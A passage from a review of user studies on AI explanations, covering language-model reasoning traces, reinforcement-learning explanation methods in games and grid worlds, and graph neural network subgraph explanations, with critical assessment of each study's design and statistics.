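| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points |

People who saw traces judged 60.4% of the answers correctly, the same share as people who saw two-sided arguments. They accepted wrong answers no more often than people who saw no explanation, and they accepted far more of the right ones. These results do not support the conclusion in the paper's abstract that traces and one-sided arguments make people accept answers whether or not they are right, and that only two-sided arguments help people tell the difference.

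Participants accepted 47% of wrong answers when they saw two-sided arguments and 54% when they saw no explanation. The case for two-sided arguments depends on this difference, but each group made only about 100 judgments of wrong answers, so a gap of that size could easily be due to chance, and the experiment is too small to rank the types of explanation.

Participants also rated whether each explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. They said yes for 83% of the one-sided arguments, even though these came from a model that had no part in producing the answer and so could not show how R1 had reached it. They said yes for only 56.5% of the traces. Participants were less accurate when they found a trace helpful. They accepted 87% of those answers and judged 56% correctly, compared with 36% accepted and 67% judged correctly when they found the trace unhelpful.

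### Finding mistakes in the reasoning

An explanation could still protect users if they noticed when its reasoning was bad. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, tested this with 800 Mechanical Turk workers. Each person read one scenario with a picture, a model's verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable, and its step-by-step reasoning. The researchers had the vision-language model GPT-4V write sound reasoning, then edited some of it to remove a necessary step, add a contradiction or mention something not in the scenario. Participants said whether the reasoning contained an error.

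Participants reported an error in 69% of the texts with a contradiction and 66% of those with an invented detail, but in only 39% of those with a missing step. They also reported an error in 16% of the sound texts, so some of their reports on the texts with a missing step were probably correct by chance. The low rate for missing steps is the most worrying result, because these were the most common fault in the unedited reasoning of six vision-language models. The question told participants that there might be an error, and readers who get no such prompt may notice fewer.

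Confident wording, such as "clear" or "without doubt", reduced the odds that someone reported an error by about two-fifths compared with neutral wording. It did not change how much people agreed with the verdict or trusted the system. Park and colleagues also found that people who agreed with a verdict reported fewer errors, which they take as a sign that agreement weakens scrutiny. But participants answered the question about errors first, so finding an error may have made them disagree.

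Written reasoning may be more persuasive than other forms of explanation. In an experiment on tutoring decisions, *AI Knows Best?* (2025) found that written reasoning made people follow the AI's wrong suggestions more often, while highlighting parts of the text had no notable effect. With both kinds of explanation, Prolific participants made the wrong decision in 84% of the cases where the AI was wrong, and tutors did so in 72%, so knowing the subject helped only a little.

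### Better decisions without understanding the model

These experiments partly answer Ma's complaint. Language models are deep networks, and researchers have now tested them with large samples of mostly non-specialists. The experiments assign participants or questions to conditions at random, so they can show whether an explanation changes decisions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* calls this utility, meaning how far an explanation helps people achieve their goal, and distinguishes it from faithfulness and plausibility.

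An explanation can be useful even if people don't understand the model. The web links in Kim and colleagues' experiment improved people's answers, but a page about Brazil's population contains no information about Theta. The experiment did not ask participants to predict how Theta would answer a new question, or which kinds of question it would get wrong. The exam experiment likewise asked whether R1's answers were correct, which a good chemist could judge without knowing anything about R1.

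Bansal and colleagues chose to measure decision accuracy because, they argue, easier substitutes, such as asking people to predict the model's output, can mislead researchers about how well people and AI will perform together. Decision accuracy can also mislead them about how well people understand the AI. In *LLM4Trust* (2026), 20 volunteers answered 12 questions with and without explanations written by a language model, and their accuracy was 29% higher with the explanations. The paper concludes that the model's reasoning improved both decisions and human understanding, but the accuracy figure supports only the claim about decisions.

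The clearest sign that participants learned something about a model comes from Bansal and colleagues, who analysed 409 comments on how people had used the AI. Ninety mentioned the confidence score, and 24 described a rule, such as accepting the answer when confidence was above 85%. Such a rule is a basic form of failure prediction, but people could work it out from the score and the feedback after each item, without any explanation. Only 17 mentioned using the explanations to check the AI's reasoning.

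People's stated trust in a language model is a poor guide to how much they rely on it. *PaperTrail* (2026) studied 26 people who used a language model to answer questions about research papers. Linking each claim to its evidence lowered their stated trust but did not significantly change how much they relied on the answers. Confidence can also be misleading. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, 2024) tested ways to prevent over-reliance and found that people in some situations became more confident after wrongly following or rejecting the model's advice.

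Records of real chatbot conversations cannot easily fill these gaps. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* points out that these records show what users write next but rarely what they believe or later decide. Someone who types "thanks" after a wrong answer may have accepted it or looked the question up elsewhere.

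## Prediction and goal tests with reinforcement-learning agents

Unlike a chatbot's answer or a classifier's label, a reinforcement-learning agent's action often can't be compared with a single correct one. Two routes through a maze may be equally good, for example. The agent's behaviour also unfolds over many moves, so an explanation of one action covers only a small part of it. For this reason, Shefin, Le and colleagues (2025) argue in *xSRL* that saliency maps and similar tools, which researchers designed for single, static decisions, are a poor fit for RL agents.

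An agent's policy is the rule that gives its action in each situation. In deep RL, a neural network computes the policy. A reward is the number, possibly negative, that the agent receives after an action. The Q(*s*, *a*) values in Anderson and colleagues' strategy game estimate expected future reward, which is the discounted rewards still to come, averaged over chance outcomes.

### Splitting a reward by hand

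In an example with invented numbers, an agent in such a game must attack either a weak or a strong enemy fort, and the discount factor is again 0.9. Destroying the weak fort earns 100 points at once. But the game then moves to a new map, and there is a one-in-two chance that the agent will have to hit a friendly town two moves later, losing 160 points. The expected loss is 80 points, which is discounted to 0.9² × 80 = 64.8.

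The strong fort takes longer to destroy. Attacking it earns 20 points now, 20 on the next move and 60 on the move after that, which comes to 20 + 0.9 × 20 + 0.9² × 60 = 86.6. It also causes 10 points of damage to a friendly fort on the next move, which is discounted to 9.

| Action | Damage to enemies | Damage to friends | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack the weak fort | +100.0 | −64.8 | 35.2 |
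| Attack the strong fort | +86.6 | −9.0 | 77.6 |

The agent attacks the strong fort, so someone watching sees it pass up 100 points for 20. The totals confirm that the agent rates the strong fort higher, but they don't show why. The separate columns show that attacking the strong fort earns 13.4 fewer points from enemies but avoids 55.8 points of harm to friends.

Reward bars plot the four numbers in the middle columns. They don't show when a loss would come or how likely it is, so −64.8 could mean a certain loss soon or a small chance of a much larger loss. The numbers are also only the agent's estimates of future reward, which can be wrong.

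### Maps, bars, both or neither

Anderson and colleagues divided their 124 students into four groups. Everyone saw the game map, the agent's action and the score. One group saw nothing more, one also saw saliency maps, one also saw reward bars, and one saw both. At each of 14 decisions, participants predicted which quarter of the map the agent would attack before seeing its choice and any explanation. At the end, they described in their own words how the agent made its decisions. The researchers scored these descriptions to measure each person's mental model, meaning their understanding of how the agent works. Each of four basic ideas was worth 25%, with small additions for subtle points and small deductions for errors.

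People who saw both reward bars and saliency maps gave significantly better descriptions than people who saw neither (p = 0.005). Neither explanation alone produced a significant improvement. In pooled comparisons, people who saw reward bars scored significantly higher than people who did not (p = 0.012), but the improvement with saliency maps was not significant (p = 0.086).

Some of the bars' advantage may come from how the researchers introduced them. Of the 46 people who wrote that the agent tries to maximise its score, 36 had seen the bars, but the tutorial described the bars as the AI's prediction of the score it will receive in future, which already contains most of that idea. Anderson and colleagues also assigned explanations to whole lab sessions instead of individuals, so anything unusual about one session could have affected many people in the same group.

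Better evidence that the bars taught people something is that eight participants noticed a flaw in the agent that few would have found by watching it play. All eight had seen the bars, although most people who saw them missed the flaw. The bars showed large expected losses from damage to the agent's own side, even for attacks on enemies. During training, the agent had made some moves at random, and some of these hit its own side, so its estimates included penalties for future mistakes that it no longer made after training.

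Better descriptions did not reliably bring better predictions. No group improved over the 14 decisions. At two of them, the agent attacked an enemy that was neither the strongest nor the weakest of a similar set, and no group did better than the 25% expected from guessing. At three others, people with both maps and bars were the least accurate, and people with neither were the most accurate. Having both explanations added more time than the sum of what each added alone, and that group ran out of time 17 times, compared with ten times for the other three groups combined. At four decisions, at least three-quarters of the people without explanations predicted correctly, which left little room for explanations to improve accuracy.

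Participants had to apply each explanation to the next case, as in Röber and colleagues' house-price test. But the next map had different objects on it, so a fact about the previous map was often useless.

### Clips of the moments that matter

Maps and bars cover one decision at a time. A behaviour summary shows clips of an agent at work, chosen to give an impression of its whole policy. The best-known method is HIGHLIGHTS, which Amir and Amir introduced in 2018. It picks the situations in which a wrong move would cost most. *From Actions to Words* (2025), which uses HIGHLIGHTS as the baseline for a newer method, gives the rule for the importance *I* of a situation *s*:

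*I*(*s*) = highest Q(*s*, *a*) − lowest Q(*s*, *a*)

A situation's importance is the difference in value between the best and worst moves. It is 2 in an empty corridor, where the best move is worth 50 and the worst 48, and 150 beside a ghost, where the best is worth 50 and the worst −100. The program runs the agent, keeps the most important situations so far, and adds the moments just before and after each. Because these situations can all look alike, a variant compares each new one with the most similar clip already in the summary and keeps only the more important of the two.

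Amir and Amir tested the method with three Pacman agents that had trained for different lengths of time. According to *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019), the highlights helped people judge the agents' relative skill correctly, and worked better than other ways of choosing clips. Judging relative skill is easier than prediction, since a viewer can pick the better player by noticing which one gets caught less. The same paper says that participants in user studies of such summaries had mostly judged how proficient an agent seemed and whether to trust it.

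*Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* (2019) gave participants a harder task, which was to view a summary and then predict the agent's actions in situations the summary had left out. The agent acted in either a small grid world or a simulator of HIV treatment. Which clips are most useful depends on how people generalise from them. One viewer may assume that the agent does the same thing in similar situations, while another infers the agent's goal and predicts from that. A program can choose clips to suit either way of generalising. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports from this line of work that how well people reconstruct the policy depends on both how the program assumes they generalise and how they actually do.

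Because HIGHLIGHTS ranks situations by the agent's own estimates, a dangerous situation that the agent wrongly rates as harmless gets a low score and may never appear in the summary.

### Guessing what Ms. Pacman is after

In most tests of RL explanations, people predict the agent's next action. But an agent learns to collect reward over a whole game, so in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) asked people to identify the agent's goal. Towers and Gyevnar had proposed objective measures for RL explanations in an earlier paper.

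The researchers trained four agents to play the video game Ms. Pacman, each with a different reward. The first earned a point for every dot it ate. The second earned points for eating energy pills and for eating ghosts, which are edible for a short time after the agent eats a pill. The third earned half a point for every moment it stayed alive, and the fourth lost half a point instead, so it learned to die quickly. Participants saw a moment from a game with an explanation and chose which of the four goals the agent had. The right answer is the goal the agent was trained on, so answers can be scored even when no single move is the right one.

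The 100 participants came from Prolific. All spoke English as a first language, lived in North America or the UK, and had finished at least secondary school. Each answered four questions with each of four explanations.

| What participants saw | Chose the correct goal | Average rating of own understanding, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| A video of the agent acting from a similar situation in its training | 53.0% | 3.56 |
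| Text and a chart of the rewards the agent expects at each of the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| A sentence describing the agent's next action | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| A saliency map of what most influenced the next action | 22.5% | 3.23 |

People who guessed would get 25% of the answers right on average, and about five in 100 would get at least three out of four right. With the video, 44 people got at least three right, compared with nine with the reward forecast, eight with the sentence and five with the saliency map.

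Even the forecast's 34.9% accuracy overstates how well it helped people identify goals. It comes mostly from the agent whose goal was to die, which people identified 50.5% of the time. That agent was the only one with negative rewards, so participants could recognize it by the minus sign. For the other three goals, accuracy was close to guessing. The sentence about the next action worked well only for the survival goal, at 46.5%, partly because participants favored that answer. They chose survival for 144 of the 400 questions with this explanation, perhaps because people expect a player to want to stay alive.

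The video worked for every goal, but better for some than others. People recognised the agent that hunted pills and ghosts 69.3% of the time, but the one that ate dots only 40.5% of the time. When they got the dot-eating agent wrong, they usually mistook it for the hunting one.

With the saliency map, by contrast, the most common answer was wrong for all four goals. When the agent was trying to die, for example, 37 of 100 answers were that it wanted to eat dots. Towers and colleagues suggest that a map can help only if the objects people consider important for a goal are the ones the network uses. Another, simpler problem is that a bright patch over a nearby ghost looks the same whether the agent is fleeing the ghost, hunting it or trying to run into it, because the ghost affects the agent's next move in all three cases. Colin and colleagues suspected a similar problem with their photos of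 foxes. The average of 22.5% is not reliably below 25%, so the evidence that maps misled people comes more from the consistent wrong answers than from the score.

People's confidence was generally a poor indicator of whether their answers were correct. With saliency maps, they were confident or very confident in 188 of their 400 answers, but only 24% of those were correct. With the sentence about the next action, they were very confident in 48 answers, but only 21% of those were correct, a lower share than for their other answers. Confidence was informative only with the video, where accuracy rose from 31% for "unconfident" answers to 60% for "very confident" ones, excluding the lowest confidence category, which had just five answers.

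Ratings of the explanations were also a poor guide to accuracy. People said they understood the sentence about as well as the video, though the video led to nearly twice as many correct answers. They rated the reward forecast lowest for understanding, although it came second in accuracy. Towers and colleagues point to two earlier studies with the same mismatch between confidence and performance. One tested pictures of the smallest visual change that would alter an agent's action. The other, *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022), compared HIGHLIGHTS with clips of typical moments and also tested reward bars.

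The ranking of the four explanations is less certain than the finding about confidence. The two most accurate methods came from Towers's own earlier work. They also describe the future, which a question about goals requires, while the sentence and the map describe only the next action. No participant watched an ordinary recording of the agent continuing to play from the moment in question. The best explanation was a recording of the agent playing, so it may have ranked first only because people learn more about an agent by watching it than by reading about it. Some participants also said the descriptions of the explanations confused them.

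Some independent evidence supports explaining more than one step. Shefin and colleagues compared nine combinations of explanations and agents in simulated tasks with safety rules. They found that a diagram of the whole policy, with similar situations grouped and actions shown as arrows, gave people a clearer understanding than explanations of single steps. Adding estimates of risk and reward to the diagram left accuracy about the same.

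### Finding out why a robot could not make coffee

When an agent does something unexpected, a user may want to know what would have made it act differently. Some RL agents contain a world model, a network that predicts how the world will change after each action. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues, 2025) adds a reverse world model, which works backwards. If the agent turned left and the user wanted it to turn right, the ordinary world model predicts the situation that turning right would have led to. From that prediction, the reverse model generates a picture of what the world should have looked like for the agent to turn right. The user can use this counterfactual explanation to rearrange the environment, without retraining the agent.

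The researchers tested the pictures on 70 people from Prolific. Participants watched videos of a simulated robot that failed to make coffee, or made it inefficiently, in a small grid world with odd recipes, some of which called for lava. In each of four scenarios, someone had moved, blocked or removed an object. All participants saw four snapshots from the robot's attempt, and 37 of them also saw, with each snapshot, a picture of what the robot had expected. Everyone identified the cause of the failure by choosing one of four objects and one of four descriptions of what had happened to it, so a random guess had a one in sixteen chance of being right.

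| Hypothesis about people who see the expected state | Result |
|---|---|
| They identify the cause of failure more accurately | Supported: 64.9% correct, against 26.5% without the pictures |
| They are more satisfied with the explanation | Supported (p = 0.004) |
| They trust the agent more | Supported (p = 0.034) |
| They find the task less mentally demanding | Supported (p < 0.001) |

Accuracy was higher with the pictures in all four scenarios. The gain was largest when an essential object had moved (86.5% with the pictures, 33.3% without). When the missing object was one the recipe did not need, only 27.0% of participants found the cause with the pictures, and 3.0% without them. The two groups took about the same time.

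This is one of the largest benefits in any of the experiments on complex models, but the task suited the explanation unusually well. Singh and colleagues deliberately trained agents that could handle only one layout, so each agent expected something close to the layout before the change. Participants could therefore look for differences between a snapshot and the expected picture. A plain photo of the original kitchen might have worked just as well, but no group was given one. An agent trained on many layouts would have less definite expectations, and its pictures could be harder to use.

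The result on trust is also hard to count as a success, because the agents failed or struggled in every scenario and a well-informed user had no obvious reason to trust them more. Some questions were about "the tool", so participants may have been rating the error report instead of the agent. Singh and colleagues present the method as one for people who are not AI experts, but they report only participants' age and gender, not their knowledge of AI.

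### Describing a policy in words

*Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested whether text helps people predict what an agent will do next, whereas participants in the coffee study explained a failure after it had happened. The method fits a decision tree to the agent's behaviour, as a surrogate. For a given situation, it gives a language model the chain of yes-or-no questions that leads to the tree's answer, and the language model writes a short explanation. In a simulated disaster, for example, the explanation might be that an engineer is moving east because a room in that direction contains rubble.

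The 29 participants, mostly college students, watched an engineer or a medic move between rooms and predicted the next move. They then read an explanation and predicted again. The researchers tested four kinds of explanation: the text based on the tree, text that a language model had written from samples of the agent's past actions, a bare template listing the tree's rules, and text by a human expert. In a separate task, participants chose the more helpful of two explanations. They also marked anything in the texts that seemed false.

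| Hypothesis | Result |
|---|---|
| People predict better with text based on the tree than with text based on past actions, the template or no text | Supported in all three comparisons |
| They predict as well as with the expert's text | No significant difference |
| They prefer text based on the tree to the template | Supported |
| They prefer it to text based on past actions | Not supported |
| They like it as much as the expert's text | Not supported: they preferred the expert's |
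| False statements make predictions worse | Supported only for statements people believed to be false, and only in the comparison with the expert's text |
| False statements make people like an explanation less | Supported only in the comparison with the template |

The odds of a correct prediction were four to 18 times higher with text based on the tree, depending on the comparison. The paper's main text and appendix give these figures for different comparisons, so only the range is reliable. The claim that this text worked as well as the expert's is based on 16 cases in which only one of the two led to a correct prediction, which is too few to show that they are equally good.

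Participants predicted much better with text based on the tree than with text based on past actions, but did not significantly prefer it. In interviews, some said they noticed that the text based on past actions did not fit the agent's strategy, but that they liked it as much or more because it could have been true of another agent. Participants also could not reliably tell which statements were false.

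The surrogate trees agreed with the agents on at least 83% of actions in this simulation, but on only 75% and 78% in two other simulated worlds. The system gave an explanation only when tree and agent chose the same action. This prevents explanations that would be plainly wrong, but users get no explanation when the agent does something the tree could not predict, which may be when they most want one.

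A more basic reason not to count this as a test of explaining reinforcement learning is that the agents appear not to have learned their behaviour. In the paper's computed tests with the same simulation, the agents followed rules that the researchers had written by hand, such as exploring every room before clearing rubble, and the study with people appears to have used the same behaviours. A policy built from such rules is easy to imitate with a tree and describe in a sentence, but a learned policy may have no short description.

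### Eight experienced players and a causal graph

*CausalXRL* (Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller, 2026) relied much more on ratings. Its method draws a graph of how quantities in a strategy game affect one another under the agent's policy. For instance, an arrow from "blue barracks" to "blue ranged units" means more barracks lead to more of those units. One graph covers the agent's behaviour across many games and another a single situation.

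The participants were eight experienced players of strategy games, recruited through an email list for graduate students. Each had played for more than seven years, and on average they had spent over 1,000 hours on such games. On five-point scales, they rated the graph for a single situation 4.63 for helping them understand the agents and 4.75 for being consistent with the agents' strategies. They rated the graph for whole games 4.50 for understanding but 3.75 for containing enough information. They rated no other explanation for comparison, and their ratings don't show how a newcomer would cope. One player needed the experimenter's help to understand two arrows that ran in opposite directions between the same units.

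The study also had a small prediction test, in which players answered eight of eight questions correctly with the graph and four of eight when they instead had SHAP values and could look back at earlier moments. If the answers were independent, a gap at least that large in either direction would arise by chance about once in 13 times. One question asked which friendly unit would be affected first if the enemy built more heavy units, and a player could look for the answer among the graph's arrows. The researchers call the results exploratory.

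*ReShap* (2026) uses a prediction test with a similar weakness. Participants see a moment from an Atari game and a readable version of the policy, and work out by hand which action the policy gives. Like the experiments with simple models, this checks whether people can read the policy. In a separate task, they rate their trust in clips of the original agent and the readable one.

### Games, simulations and the people missing from both

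Ma was right that studies of RL with non-experts were scarce. They still are, though "lacking" is now too strong. The studies using the strategy game, Ms. Pacman and the coffee robot had 294 participants in total, few if any of them RL specialists. But Milani and others, cited by Towers and colleagues, found that only 16 of 74 papers on explaining RL (22%) included a user study. Wells and Bednarz found 32% in a smaller count.

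Some existing studies use the word "non-expert" loosely. In *Abstracted Trajectory Visualization for Explainability in Reinforcement Learning*, Takagi, Tabalba and colleagues (2024) wanted to help the public discuss how a self-driving car should behave, but the nine participants in their pilot study, who had no RL expertise, were all from computer science. The participants tried to match an animation of an Atari game to one of six agents, and did no better with the new visualisation than with complete recordings.

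The settings are even narrower, since nearly all the agents played games or moved around small grids. *Can you see how I learn?* (2025) recruited participants on Prolific and studied what ordinary observers infer from watching an agent learn, but one of its two tasks used an eight-by-eight grid. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) tested explanations of several agents working together, and people made better predictions and gave higher ratings with the new explanations than with a baseline. This is a useful step beyond single agents, though participants again answered questions as observers, not as members of the team.

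A simple game makes sense for a first experiment. Anderson and colleagues built their own because commercial strategy games offer so many possible actions that no two participants would attend to the same ones. They warn that their results may not hold for more complex games. A home robot or self-driving car faces far more situations than an agent choosing which of four quarters to attack, so a summary of its behaviour has to leave out much more.

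Participants have also mostly done developers' tasks. Towers and colleagues designed the goal test to resemble debugging, and the people in the coffee study had to diagnose a fault. A passenger in a self-driving car has other questions, such as whether it has detected a cyclist or why it is slowing down, and needs the answer in seconds. The passenger also has months to watch the car and suffers the consequences of its mistakes. Participants in the Ms. Pacman test typically spent 14 minutes on four agents and faced no consequences if they misidentified the goal of the one that was trying to die.

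## Rating surveys on graph neural network explanations

GNNs have the thinnest evidence of any model type on Ma's list. A handful of studies have shown GNN explanations to people, and most of these collected ratings or preferences, which have no right or wrong answers. Many of the participants were machine-learning researchers or had a background in computing. They usually judged a picture of part of a graph, which is hard to understand without some idea of how a GNN uses links.

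### Message passing on four accounts

Each GNN layer mixes numbers from neighbouring items, a step researchers call a round of message passing. *Multi-objective Explanations of GNN Predictions* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2021) describes how a layer may add or average the messages from an item's neighbours before updating the item's own numbers.

*GNN 101* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports that some teaching material uses a graph of four items with one number each. In an invented example of this kind, the items are accounts A, B, C and D. Shared devices link A to B, A to C, and C to D. Each account starts with a number for how suspicious its activity looks. In each round, its new number is the average of its current number and its neighbours' numbers.

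| Account | Linked to | Start | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B and C | 0 | (0 + 0 + 3) / 3 = 1 | (1 + 0 + 5) / 3 = 2 |
| B | A | 0 | (0 + 0) / 2 = 0 | (0 + 1) / 2 = 0.5 |
| C | A and D | 3 | (3 + 0 + 12) / 3 = 5 | (5 + 1 + 7.5) / 3 = 4.5 |
| D | C | 12 | (12 + 3) / 2 = 7.5 | (7.5 + 5) / 2 = 6.25 |

If the network flags every account that ends at 1.5 or above, it flags A because of D, even though A's own activity was not suspicious. In the first round, D's number affects only C, so A would be at 1 after that round whatever D's number was. In the second round, D's number affects A through C. If D had started at 0, A would have ended at 0.67 and would not have been flagged. A's owner has never shared a device with D and may not know that D exists.

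A real GNN also multiplies the messages by learned weights, and each item has far more than one number. Several of the user studies use Cora, a collection of 2,708 research papers linked by citations. One common version describes each paper with 1,433 numbers.

### How GNNExplainer chooses a subgraph

The best-known method for explaining these predictions is GNNExplainer (2019). It outputs a list of important features and a subgraph, a small part of the graph that should be enough to produce the prediction. To find the subgraph, it gives each link a value between 0 and 1 that scales the messages sent along it. It then runs the network, compares the result with the original prediction, and adjusts the values to preserve that prediction with as few links as possible. After many repetitions (200 in *GraphXAIN*), it keeps the links with the highest values. The method maximises the mutual information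 between subgraph and prediction, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other.

With only three links, anyone can do the search by hand.

| Links kept | A's number after two rounds | Does the network flag A? |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 2 | Yes |
| A–C and C–D | 3.25 | Yes |
| A–B and A–C | 0.83 | No |
| A–B and C–D | 0 | No |

The explanation is therefore the chain from A through C to D, without B. A counterfactual method such as CF-GNNExplainer looks for the smallest deletion that changes the prediction. Here, that would be either of the two links in the chain.

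Removing B's link also raised A's number from 2 to 3.25, because A now averages over fewer accounts. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounding to Explanation Evaluation in Graph Neural Networks*, found the same problem in the usual computational check on GNN explanations, which feeds the network only the subgraph and tests whether the prediction stays the same. A fragment of a graph can be unlike anything in the training data, so the network's output may be meaningless. One of their networks had learned to find a house-shaped pattern in artificial graphs. It gave a 21% probability of a house when fed only the house, which was the correct explanation, and 70% when fed a less informative fragment. Computed scores are therefore a poor substitute for user studies of GNN explanations, as they were for image classifiers.

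### Reading a subgraph without training

A drawing of a subgraph often leaves out what a lay reader would most want to know. In the main example in *GraphXAIN*, a network uses a basketball player's statistics and his Twitter connections to other players to predict whether he earns more than the median salary. The dataset hides the players' names, so the explanation for node 57 is a drawing of lines to nodes 62, 302, 233 and 26. Darker lines mark more important links, but the shade doesn't show whether a link raised or lowered the predicted chance of a high salary. One of the darkest lines runs to node 62, a player with a low salary, although the network predicted a high salary for node 57.

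Even with names, distant connections would be hard to follow. To understand why the network flagged account A, a person has to accept that a stranger's behaviour counted and trace its effect through an account in between. The number of possible routes also grows quickly. Armgaan, Jain and colleagues (2025) point out in *GNNXEMPLAR* that an item in a large graph can have hundreds or thousands of others within two steps. *GraphXAIN* cuts its drawings to seven items, which makes them readable but doesn't show the reader how much was left out.

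*Design Requirements for Human-Centered Graph Neural Network Explanations* adds that the same subgraph can be drawn in different shapes, so people may not notice that two explanations are identical. Liu and colleagues exclude loops because a loop can produce a circular explanation, in which Alice is a database researcher because she cited Bob, and Bob is one because he cited Alice.

All of this gives good reason to expect lay people to struggle, but the surveys did not measure how well anyone could read a subgraph.

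### Participants, tasks and ratings

Four studies recruited participants from outside the research team.

| Study | Participants | Task | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 10 people who had used Google Scholar | Rate ten subgraphs that explain the predicted topics of research papers | Higher acceptance for subgraphs that reproduced the original prediction |
| Wu and colleagues | 70 volunteers of unstated background | Choose the best explanation of a film review's sentiment, for ten reviews | Clear preference for two of six methods |
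| *GraphXAIN* | 20 machine-learning and data-science researchers and practitioners | Rate six explanations on eight statements | Higher ratings on all eight when a written narrative accompanied the subgraph |
| Armgaan and colleagues | 60 people from computing or engineering | Choose between a text and a subgraph, five times | Text preferred in 200 of 300 choices |

Half of these 160 people had technical training. The other half may have included lay people, but neither Liu and colleagues nor Wu and colleagues reported what their participants knew about machine learning. Someone who searches Google Scholar is likely to be a student or an academic.

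Liu and colleagues told participants that they were evaluating a search engine, so that knowing the real purpose would not bias them. Each participant saw a graph of papers from the Cora dataset, a subgraph meant to explain the topic predicted for one of them, and two versions of that subgraph with a piece removed. Bar charts showed the probabilities that the graph neural network gave to seven topics in each case. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how well the subgraph reproduced the original prediction, how important each removed piece was, and whether they would accept probabilities computed from the subgraph alone.

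The researchers call the first property "simulatability", but they did not ask participants to simulate the model. They computed how closely the probabilities from a subgraph small enough to take in match those from the full graph. Participants could answer by comparing two bar charts without knowing what a GNN is, so it is hardly surprising that they accepted a subgraph more readily when its bars matched. It is a little more informative that people were more willing to see a piece as the cause when removing it changed the prediction a lot. Liu and colleagues warn that such a piece may not be the only cause or even the true one. Their significance tests appear to treat ten ratings from each of ten people as 100 independent ratings, which would make the results look more certain than they are.

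The other two studies with technical participants compared pictures with words. In *GraphXAIN*, participants saw GNNExplainer's subgraph and feature list, a narrative that a language model had written from them, or both. Agreement that the explanation was understandable averaged 3.3 out of 5 for the subgraph and 4.3 for the narrative. Agreement that it was suitable for telling others about the prediction averaged 2.8 for the subgraph, 3.8 for the narrative and 4.2 for both. The narrative alone did not significantly raise ratings of trust, insight, confidence or likely future use. All but one of the 20 participants called narratives a useful addition.

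The narrative about the basketball player shows how little these ratings can establish. It presents his position, small forward, as central to the prediction and adds that small forwards often earn more because of their versatile roles. GNNExplainer supplied only a weight for each feature, so the language model added that reason itself. The largest weight, 0.615, belonged to a different position, power forward–centre, which the narrative leaves out. A reader who sees only the narrative cannot discover this and would have no reason to rate it lower for clarity.

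*GraphXAIN* nevertheless presents its method as suitable for non-expert users. It cites a survey in which over 90% of a general audience found similar narratives convincing, but those narratives explained SHAP values and counterfactuals instead of subgraphs. Some of the statements in *GraphXAIN*'s own survey would also make little sense to lay people, such as one about whether participants would use the explanation method if they worked with GNNs in future.

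Armgaan and colleagues explain whole classes of items instead of single predictions. Their method picks typical members of a class and has a language model write a rule for the class as a short computer program. The language model revises the program where its output differs from that of the graph neural network (GNN), then puts the rule into plain words. On eight datasets, the resulting rules matched the GNN's output on 78% to 93% of test cases. In the survey, participants saw a rule as text and as one or more subgraphs, and said which communicated the GNN's reasoning better. The study classes some participants as non-experts, meaning they may work in other areas of machine learning, but all participants had at least basic proficiency in machine learning.

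Of the 60 participants, 45 chose the text more often than the picture. The preference for text was weakest, at 36 to 24, in a question where the researchers had chosen a small, simple subgraph to check that people were not favouring text out of habit. If people with this much training find a dense graph hard to read, lay people probably will too. But the preference for text does not show whether lay people would understand it, since a person can prefer the clearer of two explanations and still misunderstand it.

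### Which words matter, and to whom

The study by Wu and colleagues had the most suitable material for lay people, because film reviews need no specialist knowledge. Their network treats a sentence as a graph, with words as items and the relations between words as links, and classifies it as positive or negative with about 91% accuracy. Six explanation methods each marked the 20% of links that supposedly mattered most. Each volunteer saw ten reviews, drawn at random from 32, and chose the best explanation or explanations for each.

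The instructions told volunteers that a good explanation should be concise, informative and the rational cause of the sentence's sentiment. For the example sentence "is more of an ordeal than an amusement", the recommended choice highlighted "ordeal". The instructions described another choice as weaker because it highlighted plain words such as "more than".

These instructions are reasonable for explaining why a sentence is negative, but the volunteers could follow them without knowing anything about the network. Any fluent reader can see that "ordeal" is a negative word. The network, however, might have relied on "more of" because the phrase occurred mostly in negative reviews in its training data. A faithful explanation would then highlight "more of", but volunteers who followed the instructions would reject it for one that highlighted "ordeal", even if the network had ignored that word.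 The survey therefore measures plausibility, because people chose the words that mattered to them as readers.

*GNNXEMPLAR* shows that an explanation can describe a network accurately and still seem wrong. One of its networks predicts which users of a question-and-answer website will stay active. In the data, inactive users are mostly connected to active ones, but the method's rule for inactive users implied that they are connected to other inactive users. At first the rule looked like a mistake. When Armgaan and colleagues examined the network's predictions, they found that it was wrongly labelling the active neighbours as inactive too. The rule fairly described a network that had learned the wrong pattern. Someone who knew the website and had to pick the most sensible explanation would probably have rejected the rule and missed the network's fault.

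Wu and colleagues also used the volunteers' choices to test a new computed score, which they had devised to correct for the problem with fragments. They checked whether it ranked the six methods in the same order as the volunteers did. Its rank correlation with the volunteers' order was 0.71, compared with 0.66 for the usual score. This difference means little, because with only six methods a correlation would have to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant. A more basic problem is that the score is supposed to measure faithfulness, but the volunteers were judging plausibility. The evidence from the other two datasets is better, because the researchers knew which pattern, such as the house, determined the right answer. On those datasets, the correlation was about zero or slightly below for the usual score and 0.94 for the new one. Even so, the researchers acknowledge that a network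 may not rely on exactly the pattern that people expect.

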